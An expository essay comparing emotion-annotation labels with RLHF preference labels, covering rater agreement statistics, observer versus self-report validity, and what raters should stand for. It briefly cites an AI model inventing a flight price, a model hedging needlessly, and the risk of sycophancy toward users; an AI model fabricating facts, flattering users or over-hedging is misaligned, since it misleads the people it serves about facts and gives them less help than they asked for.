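# Do preference labels measure what raters feel or judge? The comparison with emotion labels

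## Emotion labels, preference labels and what makes a label valid

Chatbot developers pay raters to read a prompt and two responses from a language model, then pick one. Each pick is recorded as a preference label, and developers use large numbers of these labels to train models towards responses that people favour. Emotion researchers use a related kind of label. They play recordings of speech to observers, who note down the emotion they hear. In both cases, one person's label represents something nobody can observe directly, such as a feeling or a preference, and the label can be wrong. Emotion researchers have known since the 2000s that observers' labels often differ from speakers' own reports. It is less clear whether preference labels have the same weakness, partly because people disagree about what these labels should measure.

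A student may report being stressed during exam week while listeners rate her voice as calm. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset that comes close to this case. It contains recordings of 28 people, nearly all recorded once during final exams and once afterwards, answering personal questions such as what they were most grateful for. Crowd workers rated short clips on a scale from calm to excited. When the clips came in random order, the exam recordings averaged 3.63 and the later ones 3.61. When workers heard a speaker's clips in sequence, they rated the exam recordings slightly calmer than the later ones (3.59 against 3.79). These are group averages, and stress is not quite the same as excitement, so they don't prove that listeners misread any particular speaker. But someone with only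 these ratings would have had little chance of telling which recordings came from exam week.

A rater's preference label may not match what the person asking the question wants. For example, someone who asks a chatbot what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed might want to hear that the pumpkin explodes. A paid rater comparing two responses might prefer the one that explains why nobody can predict the outcome accurately and lists the relevant factors before saying what will probably happen. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) print a response much like this from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on preference labels, and count it among the model's mistakes. They suspect that the model hedges partly because they had instructed raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about uncertainty.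 They chose the prompt to illustrate the fault, so there is no asker's judgment to compare with the rater's.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the preferences of the people who asked the questions. Its 87 participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, only one of which used stored facts about them. One participant had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to work on it. The personalised response scheduled the main session for noon, because the stored facts listed that as the participant's most productive time. The participant marked the generic response "much better" and gave no reason. An outsider reading the same facts might well have preferred the personalised one. Across the comparisons where users had a clear favourite, two automatic judges picked the personalised response 67% and 81% of the time, while users picked it 45%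 of the time. Because those judges were models, we can't infer from these figures what a paid human rater would have chosen.

### How researchers and developers collect the labels

MSP-Podcast, a large collection of emotional speech, is labelled in the usual way for emotion data. Its makers cut publicly available podcasts into short clips. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) describes the current version as having 267,905 clips from 3,641 speakers, with at least five raters per clip. Each rater picks a main emotion from a list, adds secondary ones if they wish, and scores the clip from 1 to 7 on activation (calm to excited), valence (negative to positive) and dominance (roughly, how much in control the speaker sounds). According to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), the clip's emotion label is the majority choice, and its score on each scale is the raters'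 average. Software trained on the collection learns to predict these labels and scores from the recording. Some collections add a safeguard. In GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts, two more raters label a post if no two of the first group chose the same label, as *SHALA-LLM* (2026) explains.

The podcast speakers take no part in the labeling, so the labels record perceived emotion, the emotion that observers attribute to a person. Measuring felt emotion, the emotion that the person has, usually means asking that person. Jaiswal and colleagues had speakers rate themselves after each set of questions, then gave every clip to eight crowd workers. Truong, van Leeuwen and colleagues, in *Arousal and Valence prediction in spontaneous emotional speech*, had 28 video-game players watch recordings of their own sessions and rate their feelings every ten seconds; three observers then rated each of 2,400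 snippets. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in their own posts and showed each post to six strangers. Such self-reports are scarce. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, knew of only two audio collections with speakers' own ratings on scales like activation and valence, although the gaming recordings seem to be a third.

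Preference labels are used in a longer process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that human raters favour. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats OpenAI's InstructGPT procedure as the standard recipe. OpenAI first trained a language model on example answers, so that it would respond to a question instead of continuing the text. Then about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, which often came from an OpenAI customer. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine ranked responses yield 36 records of which of two responses ranked higher.

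Next, OpenAI used those records to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links the choices to the scores. In the last stage, the language model wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. No rater took part in that stage, so whatever the contractors' choices had measured reached the language model only through the scores.

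Developers collect preference labels in different ways. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to just one contractor each. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from NVIDIA, required three to five independent raters per sample and gave them guidelines, which for computer code included checking that a response had enough comments to be readable. Lambert notes that applications now also collect comparisons from people during ordinary use, such as when ChatGPT shows someone two responses side by side. RLHF is now only part of a model's later training, since developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check.

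A preference label is therefore either a user's own label, given by the person who wrote the prompt or had the conversation, or an outsider's label, given by anyone else. InstructGPT's contractors were outsiders when they labelled responses to customers' prompts. OpenAI told them to infer what the user wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, but the contractors could not see where or how the customer would use the response. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a rater may infer a different intention from the one the user had.

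### Target, reliability and validity

We can judge whether a label is good only if we know its target, which is what its makers want it to measure. Emotion researchers have at least two possible targets, felt and perceived emotion. Observers' labels are direct evidence of how a voice comes across to strangers, but a clinician can treat them only as a clue to how a patient feels. The target of a preference label might be the rater's taste, the user's interest, a fact or a company's policy, and developers do not always say which.

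Reliability is how far repeated measurements give the same result. Researchers can check it by asking the same person to label an item again later (test–retest agreement) or by comparing labels from several people (agreement between raters). In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated some comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and favoured the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Validity is how far a label measures what it is meant to measure. Poor reliability limits validity, because a label that changes from one day to the next cannot be tracking a target that has stayed the same. But a perfectly repeatable label can still measure the wrong thing.

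Dataset papers most readily report agreement between raters, but the raw percentage is easy to misread because raters who guess will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how often two raters would agree by chance if each assigned A's and B's at random in their own overall proportions. Kappa is the raters' actual agreement above that chance level, divided by the maximum possible agreement above it. It is 1 if the raters always match, 0 if they match exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative if they match less often. The table shows two invented pairs of raters, each judging 100 comparisons between a response A and a response B.

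| | Raters who pick A half the time | Raters who nearly always pick A |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 40 | 80 |
| First picks A, second picks B | 10 | 10 |
| First picks B, second picks A | 10 | 10 |
| Both pick B | 40 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the first column, both raters would pick A by chance in 25% of cases and both would pick B in another 25%. They agree in 80% of cases, which is 30 points above chance out of a possible 50, giving 0.60. In the second column, each rater picks A in 90% of cases, so by chance both would pick A in 81% of cases and B in 1%. Their 80% agreement is slightly below the 82% expected by chance, and they never agree on B.

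Published agreement figures for preference labels look less impressive after correcting for chance agreement. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators read pairs of dialogues and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying. Excluding ties, two annotators agreed 65.1% of the time, but kappa was only 0.304 because they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues call quite high. If the contractors were equally likely to choose either side of a comparison, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be roughly 0.45.

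Kappa can mislead in the other direction too. In *SimInter* (2026), two annotators who checked whether evidence supported a set of claims agreed on 93.3% of them, but their kappa was only 0.20. Nearly all the claims had received a positive label, so the agreement expected by chance was already high. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.89 for the annotators as a group. A low kappa may be due to careless raters or to items that hardly varied, and readers need the raw counts to tell which.

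### When raters agree and are wrong

None of these statistics measures validity when it compares raters only with one another. Suppose three observers watch ten people and each calls all ten happy, but only four of the ten report being happy. The observers agree with one another on all ten people and match the self-reports on four. Taking a majority vote or adding a fourth observer who reads faces the same way wouldn't help, because pooling raters cancels only the errors they make independently, and these observers all make the same errors.

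Kappa is undefined for these observers because they use only one label, which makes the agreement expected by chance 100%. The same problem can arise when observers use both labels. If they unanimously call five people happy and five not happy, kappa between any two observers is 1. But if two people in each group report being happy, the observers match the self-reports for two people in the first group and three in the second. That is five out of ten, the agreement expected by chance, so kappa between the observers and the self-reports is 0.

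The same statistic can measure reliability or bear on validity, depending on whose labels it compares. Li and colleagues used kappa to compare the strangers' majority labels with the writers' own labels, and it ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. These values are evidence about validity only if the labels are meant to capture felt emotion and self-reports are a fair guide to it.

Labels can be more reliable but less valid. Jaiswal and colleagues found that workers who heard a speaker's clips in order gave ratings closer to the speaker's own than workers who heard them in random order. For the exam recordings, the average gap between workers' and speakers' ratings on the activation scale was 1.96 points in order and 2.03 in random order. But the workers who heard the clips in order agreed less with each other, perhaps because the context influenced them differently. The effects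 are small, though statistically significant. A project that chose its labelling method by agreement between raters would have chosen random order and got labels slightly further from what the speakers reported.

### Two questions about a preference label

A preference label can be valid in two senses. It is valid in the first sense if the rater picked the response that they like or judge to be better. It is valid in the second if the rater, standing in for the person who wrote the prompt, picked the response that person would have picked.

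Emotion labelling mostly raises the second part, because nobody asks the observers how they themselves feel. A preference rater has their own preference, and may or may not record it. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists both parts among the open problems of preference data: whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and whether labels made in a workplace carry over to end users. There is some direct evidence on the second. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave crowd workers profiles of survey respondents and asked them to guess which of two answers each respondent had chosen. The workers' majority guess was right in 190 of 300 cases, or 63%, where random guessing would get about half. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, found that outsiders who read chatbot conversations missed subtleties that showed in the ratings of the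 people who had taken part.

The second part is also harder to determine for preferences than for emotions. A stressed speaker is stressed whether or not anyone labels the recording, but the person who wrote a prompt has usually never seen the two responses being compared and may have no preference between them until asked. There is also a case for having someone else rate the responses. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by InstructGPT co-author John Schulman, about whether the same person should write the prompt and rate the responses, given the risk of sycophancy. People may reward a response for flattering or agreeing with them, and an outsider has less reason to do so.

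Whether a label records the rater's own preference does not determine whether it matches the preference of the person asking. A contractor who likes blunt answers but picks the hedged one because the guidelines reward humility has not recorded their own taste. Someone asking about a medical symptom might be glad of that choice, but the person with the pumpkin would not. A contractor who sincerely likes the noon schedule has recorded their own preference accurately but got the participant's wrong.

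## How observers' emotion labels compare with what people report feeling

### Actors and gamers who rated themselves

Affective computing, the field that builds software to recognise and respond to emotion, has mostly relied on observers' labels. Researchers commonly assumed that the emotion a listener hears is close to the one the speaker means to convey. In *The expression and perception of emotions*, Busso and Narayanan (2008) tested that assumption on IEMOCAP, a set of recordings of ten actors performing scenes in pairs. Six of the actors watched video of their own improvised scenes and labelled the emotion in each turn of dialogue. Outside observers also watched the video and labelled the same turns.

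How well actors agreed with listeners depended on the kind of label. When raters chose emotion words, adding an actor's labels to the listeners' always lowered the overall agreement, whereas adding another listener's labels raised it in four cases out of six. The changes were small. On average, kappa fell by 0.022 when an actor was added and rose by 0.009 when a listener was added. When raters scored valence from 1 to 5, each rater's scores correlated at about 0.8 with the average of the other two, whether that rater was an actor or a listener. Correlations for activation were lower, around 0.6, but again they were no worse for actors than for listeners.

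So an actor and a listener could agree on how negative and how excited a line sounded but disagree on whether to call it anger. The actors seem to have been choosier about labels. They rejected every emotion on the list for 9.6% of turns, against 1.4% for listeners, and wrote in alternatives such as "irritation" and "curious". The turns they called happy or angry also had more extreme valence and activation scores than the turns to which listeners gave those labels.

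Busso and Narayanan used the actors' own labels as a guide to what the actors meant to convey, and warned that people may not be aware of their internal state. An actor can also convey fury without feeling it, so these recordings provide little evidence about felt emotion.

The gaming sessions studied by Truong and colleagues are a better test because the people in them were absorbed in a video game, not acting out a scene. The players' ratings of their own emotions correlated with the observers' average ratings at 0.33 for activation and 0.41 for valence. An earlier study of these sessions, *Assessing agreement of observer- and self-annotations in spontaneous multimodal emotion data* (Truong, Neerincx and van Leeuwen, 2008), found that observers agreed with one another somewhat better than they agreed with the players.

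Some of that gap is noise. When observers rated a few clips twice, their two sets of ratings agreed at 0.80 for valence but only 0.48 for activation on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. On the same measure, the observers' average rating agreed with the players' own ratings at 0.36 for valence and 0.27 for activation. Observers who struggle to reproduce their own activation ratings are unlikely to match the players' closely. The valence gap is harder to explain by noise, although nobody checked whether the players were consistent. The players also had more information, because they watched footage of the game alongside their own faces and voices, while the observers saw clips of about two seconds without the game.

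### What writers meant and what readers saw

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with 729 social media posts. Six strangers labelled each post. Three shared its author's age group, gender and race (the in-group), and three differed from the author on at least two of these (the out-group). Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts. Each post could receive any number of emotions from a list of 27, or "neutral".

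The table compares these labels with the authors' own. Precision is the share of an annotator's labels that the author also chose, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the annotator also chose. F1 combines the two and reaches 1 only when both are 1. Each figure is an average over the emotions, so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
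|---|---|---|---|
| In-group strangers | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Out-group strangers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models did better because they found more of the emotions that authors had chosen, but when they named an emotion, they were right no more often than the in-group strangers. Sharing the author's background helped the strangers a little. Kappa values for both the models and the strangers fell between 0 and 0.45.

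The survey asked the posts' authors to select the emotions they believed each post *expressed*, although Li and colleagues describe these labels as reports of private states. The results therefore don't establish that strangers failed to detect what the authors felt. Someone having a miserable holiday can post a cheerful beach photo and accurately label it as joyful. The strangers also had to say what the author had expressed, so the two groups disagreed on much the same question. Agreement might have been even lower if the authors had reported what they felt.

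Strangers did best when a post contained emotional words, such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly with posts like one that introduced a pet dove with a smiley but no emotional words, which its author had labeled with love, excitement and optimism. They also had difficulty with Reddit replies shown without the rest of the discussion. Some of the authors' own labels were puzzling, such as "neutral" for a post with obvious emotional language. Li and colleagues suspected that some of these labels were careless, but kept them because no outsider can check what an author felt.

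Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, separated feeling from expression. They asked 1,101 people to recall events that had caused a particular emotion and that they had posted about with a picture. For each of 7,200 posts, its author labelled the emotion felt during the event and the emotion expressed in the post. Three readers then tried to reproduce the author's answers for 1,440 of the posts.

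The main felt emotion differed from the main expressed emotion in about 10% of posts, ranging from 2% of those expressing joy to 15% of those expressing disgust. Readers' F1 was about 0.25 lower on these posts than on the full set. Mismatches could well be more common in everyday posting, because each author gave both labels in one sitting, for a post they had picked to fit a named emotion. But if the two labels matched in about 90% of posts, people hiding or changing their feelings can't account for most of the readers' difficulty.

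A bigger problem was that readers often misunderstood what had happened. Bagdon and colleagues had authors and readers each describe the event behind the post, then divided the posts into quarters by how similar the descriptions were. Readers' F1 for the expressed emotion was 0.34 in the least similar quarter and 0.61 in the most similar. Readers' descriptions also resembled one another more than they resembled the author's, and their emotion labels agreed more with other readers' (F1 of 0.57) than with the author's (0.47). Taking a majority vote among readers raised agreement with the author only to 0.48, probably because the readers were missing the same information. Paid preference raters also lack information when a prompt leaves out why the person is asking.

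The gap was wider in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*. In this 2025 study, 179 people played customers in chats with what they believed was a service bot, while students typed the replies. Participants later labelled the emotions in their own messages from one chat. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 among three outside annotators but only 0.21 between the annotators and the participants. The annotators often saw gratitude or desire where the participant had reported neither, perhaps because they relied on words like "thank you" and "want". They were more likely to miss relief or fear that the participant had reported.

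Shared experience probably explains some of the annotators' agreement. Two were trained student workers who had earlier played the bot, and the third was the study's main author. The participants had no training in using the labels. Some of the difference between 0.61 and 0.21 may therefore come from how people used the list of emotions.

### A stricter measure of agreement

For ratings on a scale, El-Tawil and colleagues used the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). An ordinary correlation is high whenever two sets of ratings rise and fall together. The CCC also drops if one set is higher overall or more spread out than the other:

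$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,r\,s_x s_y}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (m_x - m_y)^2}$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary correlation, $m_x$ and $m_y$ are the averages of the two sets of ratings, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are their standard deviations, which measure spread. The CCC is 1 only if the two ratings in every pair are identical, and it is never further from 0 than $r$.

Suppose a speaker rates three of her own recordings 1, 2 and 3 for activation, and a listener rates them 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, but the CCC is only 0.25 because the listener's ratings are all two points higher. If the speaker had given 1, 3 and 5 and the listener 2, 3 and 4, the averages would match, but the CCC would be 0.8 because the listener's ratings would be less spread out. IEMOCAP's actors similarly gave their own turns the highest or lowest possible valence score 20.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for listeners. A CCC below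 1 can therefore partly reflect differences in how people use a scale.

The next table shows El-Tawil and colleagues' figures alongside those from the gaming sessions. MuSE is the collection of students' monologues recorded during and after exams.

| Recordings | When people rated themselves | Measure | Activation | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, unscripted monologues | Right after each monologue | CCC | −0.04 | 0.30 |
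| Gaming sessions | While watching the recording | Correlation | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| IEMOCAP, acted scenes | After watching the recording | CCC | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The MuSE comparison is rough because speakers gave one rating for a monologue of about two minutes, while observers rated segments averaging 12.5 seconds. El-Tawil and colleagues applied the speaker's rating to every segment, so a calm moment in an otherwise excited monologue would count as a disagreement. When they averaged the observers' ratings over each monologue instead, the CCC for valence rose to 0.35, but the one for activation fell to −0.18, so how excited these speakers sounded was no guide to how excited they said they felt. Different habits in using the scale can't explain the negative value, because they can shrink a positive correlation but not make it negative.

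Agreement was probably so much higher in IEMOCAP for two reasons. Actors try to make emotions clear to an audience, which gives listeners more cues. The actors also rated themselves after watching the recordings, which El-Tawil and colleagues consider the likely explanation. An actor watching a scene has the same evidence as a listener and may report how the scene looks instead of how it felt.

Watching the recording doesn't seem to be enough on its own to produce high agreement. The players in the gaming sessions also rated themselves while watching, yet their correlations with observers were only 0.33 and 0.41, and their CCCs could not have been higher. Acting probably matters too. But the players could not pause the video to think, and none of these studies varied acting and rewatching separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes. If rewatching does lead people to judge themselves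 as an observer would, it raises agreement by making self-reports a worse check on what observers see.

El-Tawil and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether software trained on observers' labels can predict self-reports. They trained an audio model on the MSP-Podcast labels and tested it on MuSE. Its activation predictions reached a CCC of 0.48 with observers' ratings but only 0.03 with the speakers' own. For valence, the figures were 0.42 and 0.26. Truong and colleagues had found a similar difference in 2009, even though they trained a separate model on the players' own ratings. That model's activation predictions correlated at 0.25 with the players' ratings, while those of a model trained on observers' ratings correlated at 0.55 with the observers' ratings. They noted that the players' ratings may have been noisier, partly because each player had rated only their own sessions.

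Predictions of self-reported valence were more accurate for passages that were personally significant to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B, an openly available language model, score each passage's significance from 1 to 5. For the most significant passages, the same model's predictions of self-reported valence reached a CCC of 0.8 on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP. For the least significant, the CCC was close to 0 on MuSE and about 0.25 on IEMOCAP. Perhaps people put more of what they feel into words when they talk about things that matter to them.

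However, the model that made the best predictions had also scored the passages for significance. No speaker said which passages mattered to them, and the researchers checked only a random tenth of the model's scores for obvious errors. The model may have given high scores to passages with clear emotional wording, which would also be the easiest to predict. El-Tawil and colleagues note that the significance scores hardly correlated with valence (0.01 on MuSE and −0.14 on IEMOCAP), but the correlation would also be near zero if the model gave high scores to both very happy and very sad passages. Asking speakers to rate the significance of their own stories would be a better test. These results also concern a model's predictions, so they don't show that human listeners do better when the subject is personal.

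### Whether self-report deserves to be the standard

All these comparisons use self-report as the standard observers should match. The main argument for this is that people have information about their own feelings that nobody else has. Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues, in *Says Who?*, give the example of a student who is bored by the material but willing to work on it. A classroom observer might record "engaged concentration" for this student. But a student might also be visibly frustrated without noticing it.

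Zambrano and colleagues conclude that a student's report of an emotion and an observer's label can differ without either being wrong. They collected both for 124 middle-school students playing a science game, and used each to train software that detects emotions from what students do in the game. The software trained on students' reports seemed to pick up their underlying motivation, while the software trained on observers' labels seemed to pick up more of what was happening in the moment. If so, the two kinds of label partly measured different things, and the rate of disagreement doesn't measure how often the observers were mistaken.

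Self-reports can also be unreliable, partly because they depend on memory. In Li and colleagues' study, people labelled their own posts, which could be up to a year old. Even a short delay may matter. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), people handed objects back and forth with a robot and reported their emotions afterwards. An AI model's descriptions of emotion scored 0.86 for similarity with outside annotators' descriptions in one study, but 0.69 with participants' self-reports in another. The paper suggests that the model's descriptions reflected people's outward expressions rather than their feelings, and that participants may also have forgotten or rationalised their first reactions. Asking people sooner relies less on memory but interrupts them, and Zambrano and colleagues cite evidence that reporting an emotion can change what students feel next.

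People may also be unable or unwilling to say what they feel. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues note in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) that someone can have an emotion without being aware of it, and that people with alexithymia have trouble putting feelings into words. Zambrano and colleagues cite research showing that wanting to make a good impression affects people's answers even in anonymous surveys.

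Self-reports and observers' labels can also differ because people use emotion words differently. One student might report feeling "confused" and another "frustrated" when they mean the same experience, whereas trained observers try to apply such terms consistently. IEMOCAP's actors reserved words like "angry" for stronger feelings than listeners did. Rating scales reduce this problem, but people still have to decide what counts as a 4 out of 5.

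No blood test or brain scan can currently settle these disputes. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found no bodily measure that reliably distinguishes one kind of emotion from another. Blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and it rises during other emotions too. Brain-imaging studies find patterns that separate anger from sadness or fear, but the patterns differ from study to study. To look for such a pattern, researchers first have to decide who is angry, usually by asking the participants or relying on their own judgment. A bodily measure developed this way can't be an independent check on self-reports.

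Observers can't reliably tell what people feel from their faces either. Barrett and colleagues concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that they also make other faces when they feel those emotions, and scowl or smile for other reasons. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett shows a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams's face, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Readers interpret her expression differently once they see the full photograph.

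Other researchers have found a closer link between faces and feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan. The participants' reports of what they felt varied along 21 dimensions, and their facial movements predicted at least 12 of these. Facial movements couldn't predict the reports if the reports were only noise, so this is some evidence in favour of self-report. It contradicts Barrett and colleagues less than it may appear to, because facial movements can predict feelings across thousands of reactions and still be a poor guide to one person's emotion. The paper also found "massive individual differences in experience".

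Some of the dispute may also come from each side attacking a position the other doesn't hold. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a forum post reviewing a book by Barrett, makes this argument about Barrett and Ekman, a psychologist known for the theory that a few basic emotions have characteristic expressions. The reviewer thinks each is right to reject the view they attribute to the other.

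Self-report is the most direct evidence of felt emotion, but it can be wrong. A low CCC between observers and speakers could mean that the observers misread the speakers, that the speakers misreported their feelings, or that the two groups used the scale differently. Researchers could narrow this down by checking speakers' test–retest agreement, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency in the speakers' own reports. They could also ask speakers to rate their feelings before and after watching their recordings, which would show how much watching changes the ratings.

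### What the labels are good for

Whether these problems matter depends on how the labels will be used. In *Automatic Recognition of Self-Reported and Perceived Emotion*, Zhang, Essl and Mower Provost distinguish between what a person feels, how that person thinks others will perceive them, and how others do perceive them. They suggest that a personal assistant or a computer game will often need one of the first two. Software that helps people who have difficulty reading others' emotions needs observers' labels, because its users need to learn how others usually interpret an expression.

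The same observers' labels can therefore be valid for perceived emotion and invalid for felt emotion. A company training its staff to sound calm on the phone could reasonably use the audio model that El-Tawil and colleagues trained on podcasts, since its activation predictions moderately matched what listeners heard in MuSE. A clinic that wanted to know how agitated its patients felt should not use it, because its predictions on the same recordings had almost no relation to what the speakers reported.

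## What a preference label is supposed to stand for

When a listener labels a podcast clip "angry", the label clearly refers to the speaker's anger. A preference label could refer to any of several things. The recorded label would look the same in each case, but whether it is wrong depends on which one it refers to.

### One choice, several possible questions

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reproduces guidelines that Anthropic wrote for its raters. In one example, a user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. One response gives $317 for October 8. Another explains that the model can't look up current prices, recommends a search engine and guesses at a few hundred dollars. The model had no internet access, so the $317 price is made up, and under the guidelines, raters should never reward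 it.

A rater who likes quick answers might still prefer the response with the invented price. The person who asked might prefer it too, at least until they tried to book. The table shows different questions a developer could ask about this pair of responses, each with the closest task in emotion research.

| What the rater does | Question | The label is wrong if | Closest emotion task |
|---|---|---|---|
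| Reports their own preference | Which do you like better? | The rater likes the other one better | A speaker reports her own feelings |
| Predicts the user's preference | Which would the person who asked prefer? | That person would prefer the other one | A listener guesses what the speaker feels |
| Predicts what people in general prefer | Which would most people prefer? | Most people would prefer the other one | A listener judges how a voice comes across to others |
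| Judges a fact | Which is more accurate? | The other one is more accurate | None |
| Applies a rulebook | Which fits the guidelines better? | The guidelines favour the other one | A trained classroom observer applies set definitions |

Emotion labels can be wrong because an outsider misreads someone else's state. Preference labels have this problem most directly when the rater is predicting the user's preference. The rater is arguably worse placed than a listener labeling emotion in speech, because a speaker's emotion can affect her voice, but a prompt can't contain the user's reaction to responses the user hadn't yet seen. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI nevertheless had people other than the users reading ChatGPT conversations to help improve its models.

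A rater reporting their own preference is like a speaker reporting their own emotion. Nobody else has better evidence, although the rater may not have a settled preference to report. Preference labels have an advantage over emotion labels on questions of fact. Anyone can check what a flight costs on the airline's website, but no bodily measure can establish whether a speaker was angry.

Some researchers ask raters to predict the preferences of a crowd. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three annotators estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. An annotator who liked response A could answer that only two people in ten would agree. The researchers say this gives more reliable results than asking each annotator for their own choice. They call the averaged estimates "user preferences", although no users took part. If the three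 annotators shared a mistaken idea of what most people like, averaging their answers wouldn't correct it.

### Why a developer should listen to a rater

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons for a developer to give weight to a rater's choice. Raters might extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, provide evidence about something the designers don't know, or exercise authority over how the model behaves. Coyne argues that developers should decide which of these they want before recruiting raters, because each calls for different raters, questions and checks.

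Raters who extend the designers' judgment label the items that the designers don't have time to label themselves. They should answer as the designers would, so it makes sense to recruit people who tend to agree with the designers and to drop those who often disagree. A suitable question is "Which best fits company policy?" The designers can check the raters' labels against their own on a sample of items, and they can overrule any label they think is wrong.

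Raters who provide evidence need relevant knowledge. If the question is whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a drug, a developer should recruit people with medical expertise and ask what they know to be true. Coyne thinks agreement between such raters is a reasonable check, since people tracking the same fact should tend to agree. But raters can also agree on a mistake, so it is better to check a sample of their answers against a reliable source.

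The evidence can also be about what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. For this, Coyne recommends a representative group of raters, or people who are good at judging community opinion. Neither the designers' own labels nor agreement between raters is a good check, because the community may disagree with the designers and within itself. A second sample from the same community would be more useful, since it would show whether different raters give similar results. The developer should keep the percentages instead of reducing them to a majority verdict. If 55% of raters find a joke offensive, "offensive" is a poor summary of what the community thinks.

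Raters with authority get a say because of who they are, much as voters or jurors do. Coyne describes them as a "mini-legislature". They should be a random or representative selection of the public, and the developer must have agreed to be bound by their decisions. They could be asked directly whether the model should be able to produce a given response. Their labels have no correct answer to match, so the procedure needs checking instead, including whether the group was representative and whether the developer followed its decisions. A vote can still go wrong if the voter misunderstands the question or chooses carelessly.

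Coyne argues that even someone whom a company hires and instructs could have authority over it. Governments set up independent agencies and then don't interfere with them, and Coyne says a company could do the same.

A rater's own preference can fit more than one of these roles. A pollster would treat it as one piece of evidence about public opinion, while a developer who had given raters authority would count it as a vote. In both cases, it matters whether the rater has the preference that the label records, much more than it does when the rater is applying company policy or checking whether a dose is correct.

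Coyne expects developers to need different roles for different aspects of a response. A chatbot's designers should have the main say in whether it sounds excited or neutral, because there is no correct tone and the product is theirs. Representatives of the public should decide whether it says who won the 2020 US election or declines to answer. Coyne sees this as a question of democratic legitimacy even though the election had a factual result. Developers would therefore collect several sets of labels in different ways. Coyne leaves open how they should weigh these sets when, say, an accurate response is also offensive.

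Combining rater roles in a single set of labels often causes trouble. For example, if a developer recruits a cross-section of the public and then removes everyone who disagrees with its staff, the remaining raters no longer represent the public. The roles can be combined when designers want the model to follow the community's view of what is offensive, because raters can then serve the designers by reporting that view. In that case, the developer should choose raters who know the community well, whether or not those raters agree with the designers.

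### What projects told their raters

Early work on RLHF treated raters mainly as stand-ins for the researchers. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019), the researchers labelled about 100 comparisons themselves and sent them to a labelling company with written instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues went further and screened the raters for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers compared the results with their own. They generally looked for at least 75% agreement on both tasks, but treated this as a soft cut-off. During the project, they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They say they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as to those of the raters and of the customers whose prompts they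 used.

Elsewhere, Ouyang and colleagues describe their target as the user's intention, as the rater infers it. The two descriptions are compatible if the researchers wanted the model to do what users intended. But in that case, by Coyne's argument, they should have selected raters for their ability to work out what users meant. Agreement with the researchers measures that ability only if the researchers had it themselves.

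Screening doesn't seem to explain why the contractors agreed. A separate group, hired through the same companies but without the screening test, agreed 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the contractors who produced the training labels. Shared instructions may have been enough to produce this agreement, or one response may often have been clearly better.

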